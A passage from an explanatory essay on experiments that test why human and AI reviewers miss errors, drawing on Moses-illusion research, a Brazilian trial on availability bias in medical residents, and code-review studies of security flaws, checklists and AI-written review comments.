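The FDA, the US medical regulator, recommends similar precautions in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, which is much like highlighting a line of code. It recommends including both normal and diseased cases, and using the same cases in every arm of a study or at least drawing them from the same population. It also warns that adding abnormal cases will probably make readers perform differently than they do in ordinary practice. Code reviewers who find errors in half of their files may likewise start to search harder than they would at work.

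### Scoring the explanation

A reviewer who rejects the file because it "needs more error handling" has reported an error, but not the one in the `rstrip` line. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), developers reviewed Java code that contained a security flaw and an ordinary bug. Eight developers who missed one of the flaws, an unchecked quantity, said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They would have passed if the researchers had counted any reported problem as a success.

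In the `rstrip` experiment, a recovery should count only if the reviewer explains that the call can delete letters from the name itself, or gives a name for which it fails. Such a name is better evidence, because reviewers with the documentation can copy its warning without understanding it. Someone who points out that "draft.txt" becomes "draf" has applied the rule. Scorers shouldn't know which group each explanation came from.

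The result can depend on the scoring rule. Kumar and colleagues had an AI judge look for 562 errors that human annotators had marked in AI-written answers, once with the source text and once without it. When a small language model decided whether the judge's complaint identified the marked error, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When the judge got credit for quoting any text that overlapped with the error, the share fell slightly, from 95% to 92%. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that it often covered the error without saying what was wrong.

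The first rule depends on a language model's judgement, so the researchers tested it by pairing complaints with errors from unrelated answers. The model wrongly accepted 3 of the 598 pairs. An experimenter could run the same test on human scorers, for example by mixing in explanations that reviewers wrote about other files.

### Before or after the first judgement

The six groups receive their material after they have missed the error. The experimenter could instead give the material to separate groups before anyone judges the file, so that no reviewer has an earlier verdict to remember or defend. But if 40% of reviewers catch the error unaided, 40 people in every group of 100 would reveal nothing about how to prevent misses. Supplying the material afterwards limits the test to reviewers who missed the error, although finding 600 of them would take 1,000 reviewers.

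Judging the same work twice also produces paired data, with a "before" and an "after" verdict from each person. The usual way to analyse such pairs is McNemar's test, which ignores everyone whose verdict stayed the same and asks whether changes were equally common in both directions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, illustrate it with 161 patients who had myeloma, a blood cancer. The number in complete remission rose from 65 to 75 after an additional treatment, because 16 patients entered remission and 6 left it. The test statistic is

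z = (16 − 6) / √(16 + 6) = 2.13

which gives a p-value of 0.033. The other 139 patients don't affect it. For small samples the researchers recommend a variant called the mid-p test over the traditional exact version, which is too cautious. For these patients the two give 0.035 and 0.053.

The test needs to count changes in both directions. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who reconsidered their diagnoses switched from a right answer to a wrong one as often as from wrong to right. Anyone who had followed up only the wrong answers would have seen the corrections but not the new errors, and concluded that reflection works.

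Braz and colleagues followed up only with the 80 developers who had missed a vulnerability. After a warning that the code contained one, 20 of them found it. The researchers applied McNemar's test and reported a p-value of about 0.00002, which is what the test gives for 20 changes in one direction and none in the other. But none of the 80 could have changed in the other direction, because they had all missed the vulnerability at first. When changes can go only one way, even six recoveries are enough for significance in the exact version of the test, whether they came from the warning or from chance. A group that looked again without a warning would have provided a proper comparison. In the `rstrip` example too, the experimenter should compare recoveries between groups, such as 55 out of 100 and 10 out of 100, instead of applying McNemar's test within a group.

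An AI evaluator can be tested on the same item both with and without the source, because a fresh run has no memory of the previous one. Using the scoring rule based on a language model, Kumar and colleagues counted 173 errors that their judge found only with the source and 25 that it found only without it. Some of those 25 may be due to random variation between runs, but they are a reason to check the assumption that extra help never makes an evaluator perform worse.

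People do remember images they have seen before, and radiology researchers have studied this because they often show the same images to the same doctors under two conditions. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 published experiments open to this problem. In 46 of them, the researchers had left a gap between viewings. Among the experiments that reported either a gap or no gap, the median was 14 days. Earlier work cited in the review found that 50 days were enough to remove any conscious memory of the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between viewings.

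A gap of a day or two is too short to rule out memory of the earlier cases. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, showed radiologists new chest X-rays after a median gap of about 35 hours, half of them from patients they had seen in the first session. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of those patients and 20% of patients they had never seen, so only some of the apparent memory was false.

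Researchers comparing two kinds of image can also cancel out the effect of memory by having half the doctors start with each kind. This doesn't work for a supplied fact, because reviewers can't unlearn the rule for `rstrip` before a second review. The review with the fact always has to come second, so it may also benefit from practice. The experimenter uses the group that received nothing to measure the effect of practice, so that group must wait exactly as long as the others between reviews.

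Delays also have drawbacks, because over several weeks a reviewer may come across `rstrip` elsewhere or become stricter in general. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which covers studies of doctors working with and without AI decision aids, raises the same concern about changing diagnostic criteria. The delays in those studies ranged from a few hours to two months.

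Reviewers may also stick to their first verdict, an effect called anchoring. The medical students kept their original diagnosis in 83% of cases. Anchoring tends to lower the number of recoveries in all six groups, so the differences between them may understate the effect the same documentation would have had before the first verdict. A delay may not weaken anchoring, because a reviewer can forget the code and still remember approving it.

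Some experiments should include the effects of memory and anchoring. If a company plans to show documentation immediately after a reviewer approves a file, it should test that sequence, just as the FDA accepts an immediate second reading for software that doctors will use as a second reader. To find out why reviewers missed the error, it is cleaner to give separate groups the material before they review the file.

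### Asking what the reviewer knew

A quiz seems a more direct way to find knowledge gaps, but its timing matters as much as that of the documentation. A reviewer who is asked about `rstrip` just before the review learns what to look for. *Practice testing enhances learning but not attitude change from persuasive texts* measured a similar effect on readers. People who answered questions about biodiversity before reading a text on it got 4% right, but after reading they scored 45% on the final test, compared with 30% for people who had taken no earlier test. In a second study, with a text about wolves, the scores were 43% and 28%.

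One way round this is to ask people how much they know instead of testing them. *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning* did so to avoid giving students cues about the material. Asking wouldn't work well for `rstrip`, because reviewers who mistakenly think it removes a suffix will say they know it.

A better solution is to give the quiz long before the review. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". The experimenter could similarly hide one question on `rstrip` among forty about Python, without mentioning file names. For example, the question could be what `"banana".rstrip("an")` returns. Someone who knows how `rstrip` works will answer "b", while someone who expects it to remove a suffix will answer "banana",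 because "banana" doesn't end in "an".

The quiz also shouldn't reveal the correct answers. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* compared people who had studied the correct answers shortly before reading misleading stories with people who had only recalled the answers. Only studying protected people from repeating the stories' errors later. The experiments measured whether people repeated errors, not whether they noticed them, so the result only indirectly supports a quiz without feedback.

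Questions asked after the review have a different problem, because the review can change what the reviewer believes. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) studied questions with a false premise, like the one about Moses and the ark. People who failed to notice an error became more likely to give it as an answer in a later knowledge test. Some of them had known the correct answer beforehand, so testing afterwards can make unused knowledge look like a knowledge gap. Similarly, a reviewer who has just approved `rstrip(".txt")` may come to believe that it removes an extension.

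If the reviewer has seen the documentation before the quiz, the bias runs the other way, because someone who has just learned the rule will pass. Asking "did you already know this?" is no better, since a fact often seems obvious once one has heard it. The quiz could only go between the first verdict and the documentation, but there the questions may themselves trigger a recovery. Braz and colleagues asked about security knowledge and practice at that point, so the questions, as well as the warning, may have contributed to some of their 20 recoveries.

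With an AI evaluator, the experimenter can ask the question of a fresh copy of the model that has seen neither the code nor the documentation. If it answers wrongly, it may still know the fact and have failed to recall it.

An early quiz is most useful when combined with the six groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the reviewers in each group had answered the "banana" question correctly two weeks before their first review. Among those who saw only the highlighted line, 25 of the 50 who had passed the quiz and 5 of the 50 who had failed it caught the error. Among those who also saw the documentation, 40 and 30 did. Of the 40 additional recoveries, 25 therefore came from reviewers who hadn't known the rule and 15 from reviewers who had. Those 15 had either not thought of the rule or not worked out what it did to the file names.

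## People who miss errors they have the knowledge to catch

Experiments suggest that real people often fail to use what they know, as the 15 reviewers did in the invented example. Most of these experiments use questions with a false premise, like the one about Moses and the ark, which people tend to answer with "two". Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. Research on doctors seems to point the other way, because doctors who know more about the relevant diseases make fewer mistakes of a kind usually blamed on careless thinking.

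### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson ran the first experiments in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable and checked that participants knew the relevant facts. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants overlooked the error 52.3% of the time across four such questions. According to an article on the website Brewminate, 80% of participants missed the error in the question about Moses. If that figure is right, the error in that question must have been harder to notice than average.

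In another experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, put the false name at the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether each statement was true. Participants missed fewer errors but still missed 26.5% of them. Both the task and the position of the name had changed, so it's unclear which change helped. Judging whether a statement is true is closer to an evaluator's job than answering a question is.

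Experimenters usually check what people know by asking them at the end for the correct name, with questions such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" They then exclude a person's response to any trick question whose fact that person couldn't supply. This is a strict test, because people can know that it wasn't Moses without being able to recall Noah's name. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, add that people may be tired by then, as well as misled by the questions they have just answered. The check therefore probably excludes some responses from people who did know the fact, but the remaining misses are fairly clear cases of people not using what they knew.

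Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a false premise, and always offered the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants later supplied the correct name or term for 73% of the questions. They had missed 54% of the errors overall and 52% when counting only facts the participants knew, so ignorance explained very few of the misses. Fazio describes a similar study in which Duke University undergraduates missed 41% of the errors, again counting only facts they later showed they knew.

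The constant reminder that a question might be unanswerable makes it unlikely that people notice the error but ignore it out of politeness. They also don't seem to lack motivation. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran two further experiments with about 600 students, some of whom gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. These students missed an average of 7.8 errors out of 20, compared with 8.9 for students with no money at stake, but they gave no more correct answers overall. They chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, so the money seems to have made them more cautious but no better at finding errors.

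People also fail to use what they know when they judge ordinary statements. Hearing a claim repeatedly makes it seem truer, and in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found that this happens even with claims people know are false, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. An evaluator who has seen the same mistake in several earlier documents may therefore be more likely to accept it.

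### Studying the facts first

If people miss an error because the right fact doesn't come to mind, reminding them of it shortly beforehand should help. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by having people study the facts before they answered the questions. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reports that studying made people faster and improved their knowledge of the answers, but did not help them detect more errors.

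In two of Reder and Kusbit's experiments combined, people missed 31% of the errors after studying the facts and 35% without studying them, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments. In a later experiment, they missed 24% after studying and 29% without. If studying never makes anyone miss an error, it prevented about 11% of the misses in the first two experiments and 17% in the later one, and even these small gains may be due to chance.

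In a related experiment by Reder and Cleeremans, also in Büttner's table, people who had to watch for errors gave the correct response 59% of the time when they had memorised the facts, compared with 36% when they hadn't. The share of errors they overlooked fell only from 40% to 34%. Büttner attributes the rise in correct responses mainly to fewer "don't know" answers. For example, someone who didn't know who built the ark could reject Moses after learning that it was Noah. The supplied facts therefore seem to have filled knowledge gaps but done little for people who would have answered "two" without hesitation.

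Kamas and colleagues had all 27 of their student participants study the facts first. The students read 72 sentences, such as "Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark", for at least five and a half seconds each, then answered 72 questions, half of which contained an error. They still missed 29% of the errors. They missed 24% when the sentence they had studied put the key name in capitals ("NOAH") and 33% when it put the answer in capitals ("TWO"). But these differences seem to reflect how ready the students were to call a question faulty, because their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

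These are unusually clean tests of a supplied fact because they reveal almost nothing about where the errors are. A student who has read 72 true sentences cannot tell from them which of the 72 questions are faulty. If the experimenter had waited until a student answered "two" and then said "Noah took the animals on the ark", most students would presumably have seen their mistake at once. The recovery rate would then have been nearly perfect, even though most of the students who recovered already knew the fact.

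Kamas and colleagues explain the illusion by *partial matching*. When people read a question, they compare it with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because he and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, but almost nobody accepts a question about how many animals Nixon took on the ark. Some tolerance for mismatches is useful because people rarely meet a fact in the exact words they learned.

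Another possible explanation is that people skip over the wrong name. Reder and Kusbit tested this by showing questions one word at a time and recording how long people spent on each word. People who missed the error spent at least as long on the wrong name as people who caught it, so they had apparently read "Moses" and accepted it.

### Help that adds no missing fact

Several experimenters have reduced the illusion without teaching people anything they needed to know. Kamas and colleagues put the false name in capitals to draw attention to it ("How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?"). In another experiment, they asked a preparatory question just before the trick question. Some preparatory questions brought out a difference between the false name and the correct one, such as "What sea did Moses part?", and others were unrelated. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans asked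 people to judge whether questions were correctly phrased, and told some to put accuracy first and others to balance accuracy and speed. Büttner's table gives the share of errors that people missed in each condition.

| Help | Missed without it | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| False name in capitals | 36% | 23% |
| False name in capitals, counting only facts people knew | 32% | 27% |
| Preparatory question that brings out a difference | 42% | 30% |
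| Instruction to put accuracy first | 33% | 18% |

Most of these gains are larger than the 4 or 5 points that came from studying the correct facts, although the experiments used different people and questions. Some of the improvement came from a greater readiness to report errors. With capitals, people also rejected more sound questions, 9% instead of 4% in the first experiment and 6% instead of 4% in the second. Their sensitivity improved only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.83 in the first and from 0.83 to 0.86 in the second. Büttner's table doesn't give false alarms for the instruction to put accuracy first, so extra suspicion could account for part of that gain.

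In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz found that when questions were printed in a hard-to-read typeface, people noticed more errors but gave fewer correct answers to a question that contained no error. If an experimenter supplied documentation as a poor photocopy, some evaluators might therefore catch an error they had missed because the text was hard to read, regardless of its content.

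People almost certainly knew the answer to the preparatory question about which sea Moses parted, and the question didn't mention Noah or the ark. Participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed different types of question, so the help probably didn't make them suspicious. It seems to have worked by reminding them how Moses differs from Noah. A question about something the two have in common ("What religions study the story of Moses?") had almost no effect, and people missed 41% of the errors after it.

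Expertise also helps, within limits. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil, when they were looking for gold. Students caught more errors in their own subject than in the other, but they still missed some in their own, even when the errors were bold and underlined. They had met these facts many times, and the underlining showed them where to look, so they probably didn't miss the errors through ignorance or by looking in the wrong place.

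People who miss an error may still be affected by what they know. Beucler and colleagues made people answer quickly while keeping something else in mind, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. People who overlooked an error were less confident in their answer than they were on sound questions, even when they had to answer quickly. Others caught the error immediately. Recording only whether a reviewer approved the code would miss these differences in confidence. A reviewer who approves the `rstrip` line with unusually low confidence may have partly recalled the rule, and asking for a confidence rating before supplying any documentation takes little effort.

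### Teaching doctors a week in advance

Doctors can make a mistake much like the Moses illusion when a patient's illness resembles one they saw recently. Psychologists call this *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes easily to mind. Van Oostendorp and Kok produced a similar effect in a Dutch experiment, where some people memorised word pairs linking the false name in a trick statement to its setting before judging the statement. According to Büttner, this raised the share of errors missed from 17% to 32% when the false name was less similar to the correct one, and from 30% to 44% when it was more similar.

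In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tried to protect doctors from the bias by teaching them about diseases beforehand. They randomly assigned 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil to study diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. In a two-hour session, the residents diagnosed written cases and listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. They then picked out the findings that pointed strongly to just one disease and compared their lists with those of four experts.

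A week later the residents took part in what the researchers presented as two separate studies. In the first, they read several cases with a diagnosis attached and rated how likely it was to be right. One case, included to bias them, described either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. Next they diagnosed new cases. Three of these resembled bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but the correct diagnosis was always something else. A resident who had just read about hepatitis might therefore misdiagnose the three jaundice cases as hepatitis.

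Two internists scored the diagnoses without knowing which residents had studied which diseases. They gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was correct, half a point if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong. The average scores were as follows.

| | Cases resembling the disease just seen | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Resident had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Resident had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

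Residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 16 points higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval 5 to 27) on the cases designed to mislead them. They also named the recently seen disease half as often, averaging 0.30 of the three cases compared with 0.60. On the other cases, the difference was only 5 points, which could easily be chance.

For these other cases, the paper reports scores of 0.36 for "immunised" residents and 0.41 for "non-immunised" ones. "Immunised" means that a resident had studied the diseases related to the biasing case. The "non-immunised" residents had studied the diseases relevant to the remaining three cases, so their slightly higher score does not show that the teaching backfired.

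Teaching seems to have helped more on the misleading cases (16 points) than on the others (5 points). Since every resident had studied one group of diseases, testing that difference is the same as testing whether the "immunised" residents did better over all six cases. They averaged 0.38 and the other residents 0.33, but Mamede and colleagues did not find this difference significant (p = 0.17). The trial is therefore good evidence that teaching prevents errors on misleading cases, but weaker evidence that it protects against bias beyond making doctors better at diagnosing these diseases.

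### How the delay reduces the leak

A resident who had learned about jaundice a week earlier, in what seemed to be a different study, had little reason to see the lesson as a hint about a test case. Residents also received no information after a wrong diagnosis that could have revealed the mistake. The test mixed cases from both groups of diseases, and each resident had studied only one group. Some residents may have recognised the topic, but they would still have had to work out which of several similar diseases the patient had.

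The comparison group is a better control than an untaught group would be. Its residents spent the same two hours on the same exercises, with the same kind of expert feedback, but studied other diseases. Their lesson served as a sham fact for the cases they hadn't prepared for. If two hours of weighing diagnoses had simply made residents more careful in general, both groups would have benefited.

A drawback of the delay is that if teaching has no effect after a week, the experimenter can't tell whether the fact was useless or forgotten. In the Brazilian trial, participants evidently remembered the lesson long enough.

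The trial cannot show which part of the lesson worked. Residents may have learned new facts about the diseases, but they also practised comparing them. A resident who already knew the signs of coeliac disease, which resembles inflammatory bowel disease, might have thought of it a week later just because it had come up in the exercise. In that case the lesson would have made existing knowledge easier to use without filling any gap. A third group that studied the same diseases without comparing them would show how much the comparisons contributed. A knowledge test well before the lesson would show who had needed the facts.

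The companion study of 62 residents in Rotterdam, described earlier, measured the residents' knowledge but did not assign it. On the biased cases, the less knowledgeable half gave the misleading diagnosis nearly three times as often as the other half. Mamede and colleagues found little difference on the unbiased cases, where the averages were 0.61 and 0.52 out of four, so the gap appeared only when something misled the residents.

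That pattern suggests that knowledge protects against bias in particular, but the evidence is weak. Across all the residents, the biasing cases did not significantly increase this type of error (p = 0.43), and even among those with less knowledge the increase fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The two halves had similar amounts of clinical experience, but they may have differed in other ways, such as memory. The Brazilian trial, which randomly assigned what participants learned, is stronger evidence that knowledge itself makes a difference.

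### Having a fact and being able to use it

Mamede and colleagues conclude from the Brazilian trial that doctors are susceptible to bias mainly because they lack knowledge, not because they reason badly. This can be consistent with the Moses illusion, in which people who know the fact still miss about half of the errors, because the two lines of research measure different kinds of knowledge. People pass the knowledge check for the Moses illusion if they name Noah when asked directly. The Rotterdam residents had to recognise within two seconds whether a finding belonged to a disease, which requires a much stronger link between the two, so a person could easily pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

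Cantor and Marsh's results suggest that stronger knowledge makes missed errors rarer without ruling them out, because graduate students still missed some errors in their own field. Poor knowledge of the Bible therefore probably doesn't fully explain why people fall for the Moses illusion. Calling the students' lapses a lack of knowledge would stretch the term until it covered every lapse, a problem that also arose over knowing when a rule matters.

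Each side's choice of material also favours its conclusion. Experimenters who study the Moses illusion pick facts that nearly everyone knows, so few participants lack the relevant knowledge. Mamede and colleagues chose difficult cases, and even residents who had studied the right diseases scored only 0.40. Neither set of experiments can therefore be used to estimate what share of missed errors in ordinary work comes from missing knowledge. A reviewer checking a widely used library is probably more like the participants in the Moses illusion studies, while one checking an unfamiliar system is probably more like the residents.

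Most of these participants were answering questions or making diagnoses, not checking somebody else's work. But Kamas and colleagues included a group whose only job was to say whether each question was faulty. This group missed 38% of the errors, about the same as the 37% missed by people who also had to answer the questions. Having only this job made people readier to report errors but did not significantly improve their sensitivity. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a dedicated reviewer will use knowledge that a busy author doesn't.

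The timing of a supplied fact and the material around it greatly affect how strongly a recovery indicates a knowledge gap. Suppose a reviewer misses an error, studies a long list of facts that includes the needed one, and later judges the work again. Ignoring the effect of a second look, studying might correct 70% of misses by reviewers who had lacked the fact, since Kamas's students still missed about 30% of errors after studying. Reder and Kusbit's results suggest perhaps 15% for reviewers who already knew it. With these rough figures, a recovery would raise the probability of a knowledge gap from 50% to about 82%. In the earlier example, where the experimenter's fact helped almost everyone, a recovery raised it only to 55%.

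A software company could adapt the Brazilian trial to find out whether teaching prevents missed errors. It would randomly assign half of its reviewers to spend an hour comparing `rstrip` with `removesuffix` on names such as "invoice.txt" and "report.txt", and the other half to spend an hour on a different pair of functions that people often confuse. A week later, everyone would review ordinary files that use all four functions, some of which contain errors. If each group caught more errors in the functions it had studied, without more false alarms, the company would have good reason to extend the training. To learn whether the reviewers had lacked the rule or needed practice recognising when it applies, the company would also have to test a group that only read the documentation.

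## Code reviewers given a warning and a second look

Code reviewers also miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues mentioned earlier, 20 of the 80 reviewers who had missed a security flaw found it after a warning that didn't say what the flaw was or where it was.

The researchers recruited 146 people through programmers' forums, social media and personal contacts. Most worked as software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security. The code contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws, assigned at random.

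Eighty participants received code with an SQL injection vulnerability, a flaw familiar from textbooks. The program looks up an employee by taking whatever the user types as an ID and pasting it into a database command. Typing `' OR '1'='1` makes the database look for employees whose ID is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them.

The other 66 received code that accepted a whole-number quantity from the user without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. For example, if a program subtracts the days requested from an employee's holiday balance, a request for −5 days adds five. Both flaws come from trusting what the user types, but a reviewer can recognise the first from a well-known attack and has to think of the second unaided.

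| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 | 45 |

In the first review, 65% found the SQL injection and 21% found the unchecked quantity. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 18%, but its table gives 21%.) The detection rate was therefore about three times as high for the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. After the warning, 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 13% for the unchecked quantity.

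### What a recovery without the fact shows

Between the two reviews, participants learned that the study was about security, read a definition of a software vulnerability, and answered questions about their security knowledge and habits. None of this seems to have explained how an SQL injection works or suggested trying a negative number. So unless they looked something up, the 20 who recovered must already have had the knowledge they needed during the first review.

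A recovery after a bare warning is more informative in one respect than a recovery after documentation, because a warning does very little to help someone who has never heard of SQL injection. But it leaves two explanations open. Recognising an SQL injection takes little reasoning, so those 13 reviewers had probably not been thinking about security. Some of the seven who found the unchecked quantity may have needed the extra time to work out what a negative number would do.

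The 60 failures are harder to interpret. A warned reviewer still has to search the whole change and may give up or stop at some other problem. Lack of knowledge is a plausible reason for missing the SQL injection even after a warning, but a less plausible one for missing the unchecked quantity, because every Java programmer knows that an integer can be negative. Some of the 45 may instead have lacked the rule that one should check every number a user enters.

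The participants' explanations fit this reading. After revealing the flaw, the researchers asked everyone why they had found or missed it. Reviewers who found the SQL injection after the warning mostly said they had needed a reminder to think about security. "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices", one wrote. Three said they had noticed the flaw the first time but weren't confident it was a flaw, so the warning made them readier to report an error they had already seen.

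Among the reviewers who never found the SQL injection, seven blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, and only four said they had overlooked details or looked at other aspects of the code. Among those who never found the unchecked quantity, six blamed a lack of knowledge, ten said they hadn't paid enough attention, nine said they had focused on other things, and eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

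Participants gave these reasons after seeing the answer, when "I wasn't paying attention" may be easier to admit than "I didn't know". The measures of knowledge were also self-reported, such as whether participants had taken security courses or kept up with security news. Participants who found the SQL injection in the first review scored higher on these measures, but none of the measures had a significant effect in an analysis that covered both flaws and controlled for other differences, such as how often participants reviewed code.

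Everyone who looked again had been warned, so the second look alone may explain some of the recoveries. The ordinary bug provides a rough check, since 76 participants found it in the first review and nobody found it in the second. Rereading alone therefore seems to have helped little, although people searching for a vulnerability had less reason to report an ordinary bug.

A bigger weakness is that nobody reviewed correct code, so the experiment can't show how many warned reviewers would have objected to something harmless.

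### Instructions and checklists

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided the problem of the second look by giving separate groups different instructions before they saw the code. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered website users. The code had two flaws. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old way of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly.

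One group received no instructions about security. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instructions as the second group, plus a checklist. One got a general checklist with 22 questions, and the other got one with only the seven questions relevant to this code.

| | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
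|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instructions alone prevented about 45% of misses for the logged password and 50% for MD5, assuming they never made anyone overlook a flaw. They contained no facts about either flaw, so about half of the misses seem to have come from reviewers who could have caught the flaw if they had been thinking about security. However, nobody reviewed correct code here either.

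Adding a checklist to the instructions made no significant difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. For MD5, the group with the tailored checklist did 7 points better than the group with instructions alone, with a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to 28 points.

The checklist also seems to have listed what to examine without stating that MD5 is broken. Some reviewers said it had reminded them of the problem, and others said it had prompted them to look for more information. One searched Google to check how strong MD5 is. But a reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe can consider the relevant question and move on. "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable", wrote one participant who had used a checklist and missed the flaw. The result is therefore evidence about reminders, but little evidence about whether supplying the missing fact would help.

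MD5 would be a good flaw to test that with. Among participants without security instructions who missed the MD5 flaw, ten blamed a lack of knowledge or experience and five had focused on other things. In the group with instructions alone, seven blamed a lack of knowledge and one had assumed that another part of the software could change the setting. Reviewers who are thinking about security and still miss this flaw seem to do so mostly because they don't know enough about it, and one sentence could tell them what they need. An experimenter could give half of the instructed reviewers a sentence on the weakness of MD5 and the other half a similar sentence on something the code does correctly.

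Developers' accounts of their ordinary work also point to both causes. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what they focus on when reviewing code, and only nine mentioned security. When the researchers then raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. The most common reason given for why security is hard to check was a lack of knowledge or training, which 44 named.

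The researchers also interviewed ten developers, seven of whom assumed that another team or part of the system takes care of security. If a reviewer is wrong to assume this, the missing fact is about one particular system, so the system's documentation might supply it but a security course won't.

Mentioning security doesn't always work, at least when people are writing code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without an AI assistant, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Few explicitly considered security when using the assistant, and none produced a fully secure program. Evidence on checklists is mixed too. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that they help with complex reviews but may make reviewers perform worse on simple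 ones.

### A comment about a similar bug

A comment on one bug can remind reviewers to look for others like it. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this on 85 developers, each of whom reviewed one of two pieces of Java code. Each piece contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment, supposedly by an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many participants in each group found the other.

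In the first piece of code, the matching bugs were missing checks for "null" (Java's term for an absent value), which can crash a program. The comment identified the kind of error but not where the second one was. Of the participants who saw the comment, 13 out of 21 (62%) found the second missing check, compared with 2 out of 17 (12%) of those who didn't see it.

Java programmers know what null is, and participants who missed the bug when they had no comment said they don't usually check for null or hadn't considered it. Spadini and colleagues therefore regard the comment as a reminder. The comment may also have changed what reviewers counted as an error. Many programmers think whoever calls a function should make sure its inputs exist, but a colleague's complaint suggests that in this project the function should check.

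In the second piece, the matching bugs returned a wrong value in an unusual case, something reviewers normally look for. With the comment, 10 of 22 reviewers found the second bug, compared with 8 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Half of the participants who were asked about the comment's influence still said it had influenced them "extremely". Some of them would probably have found the bug anyway, which is another reason to be cautious about reviewers' explanations of their own successes and failures.

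The comments might have distracted reviewers from the third bug. In the first piece of code, 67% found it with the comment and 82% without. In the second, the figures were 59% and 64%. Spadini and colleagues found neither difference significant and concluded that comments don't distract reviewers, but with about 20 people per group they could have missed a moderate effect.

### AI comments and AI-written code

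Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, human reviewers' comments per line of changed code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. If fewer comments mean less attention, reviewers will probably miss more errors that they know enough to catch, and help that directs their attention will matter more.

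AI-written comments can focus a reviewer's attention too narrowly. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers of small programs with planted problems. The developers worked without help, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from one that named every planted problem. With GPT-4's review, they reported a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as without help. GPT-4 had already named an average of 42%, so the developers added few of their own. They mostly focused on the lines that its comments mentioned.

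Developers who started from the complete review usually reported every planted problem. A current model would probably come closer to a complete review than GPT-4, which is now old. But the developers' high detection rate doesn't show what they had been missing, because a single comment could supply the location, the relevant fact and the verdict. One comment, for example, said that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 when it should use base 16.

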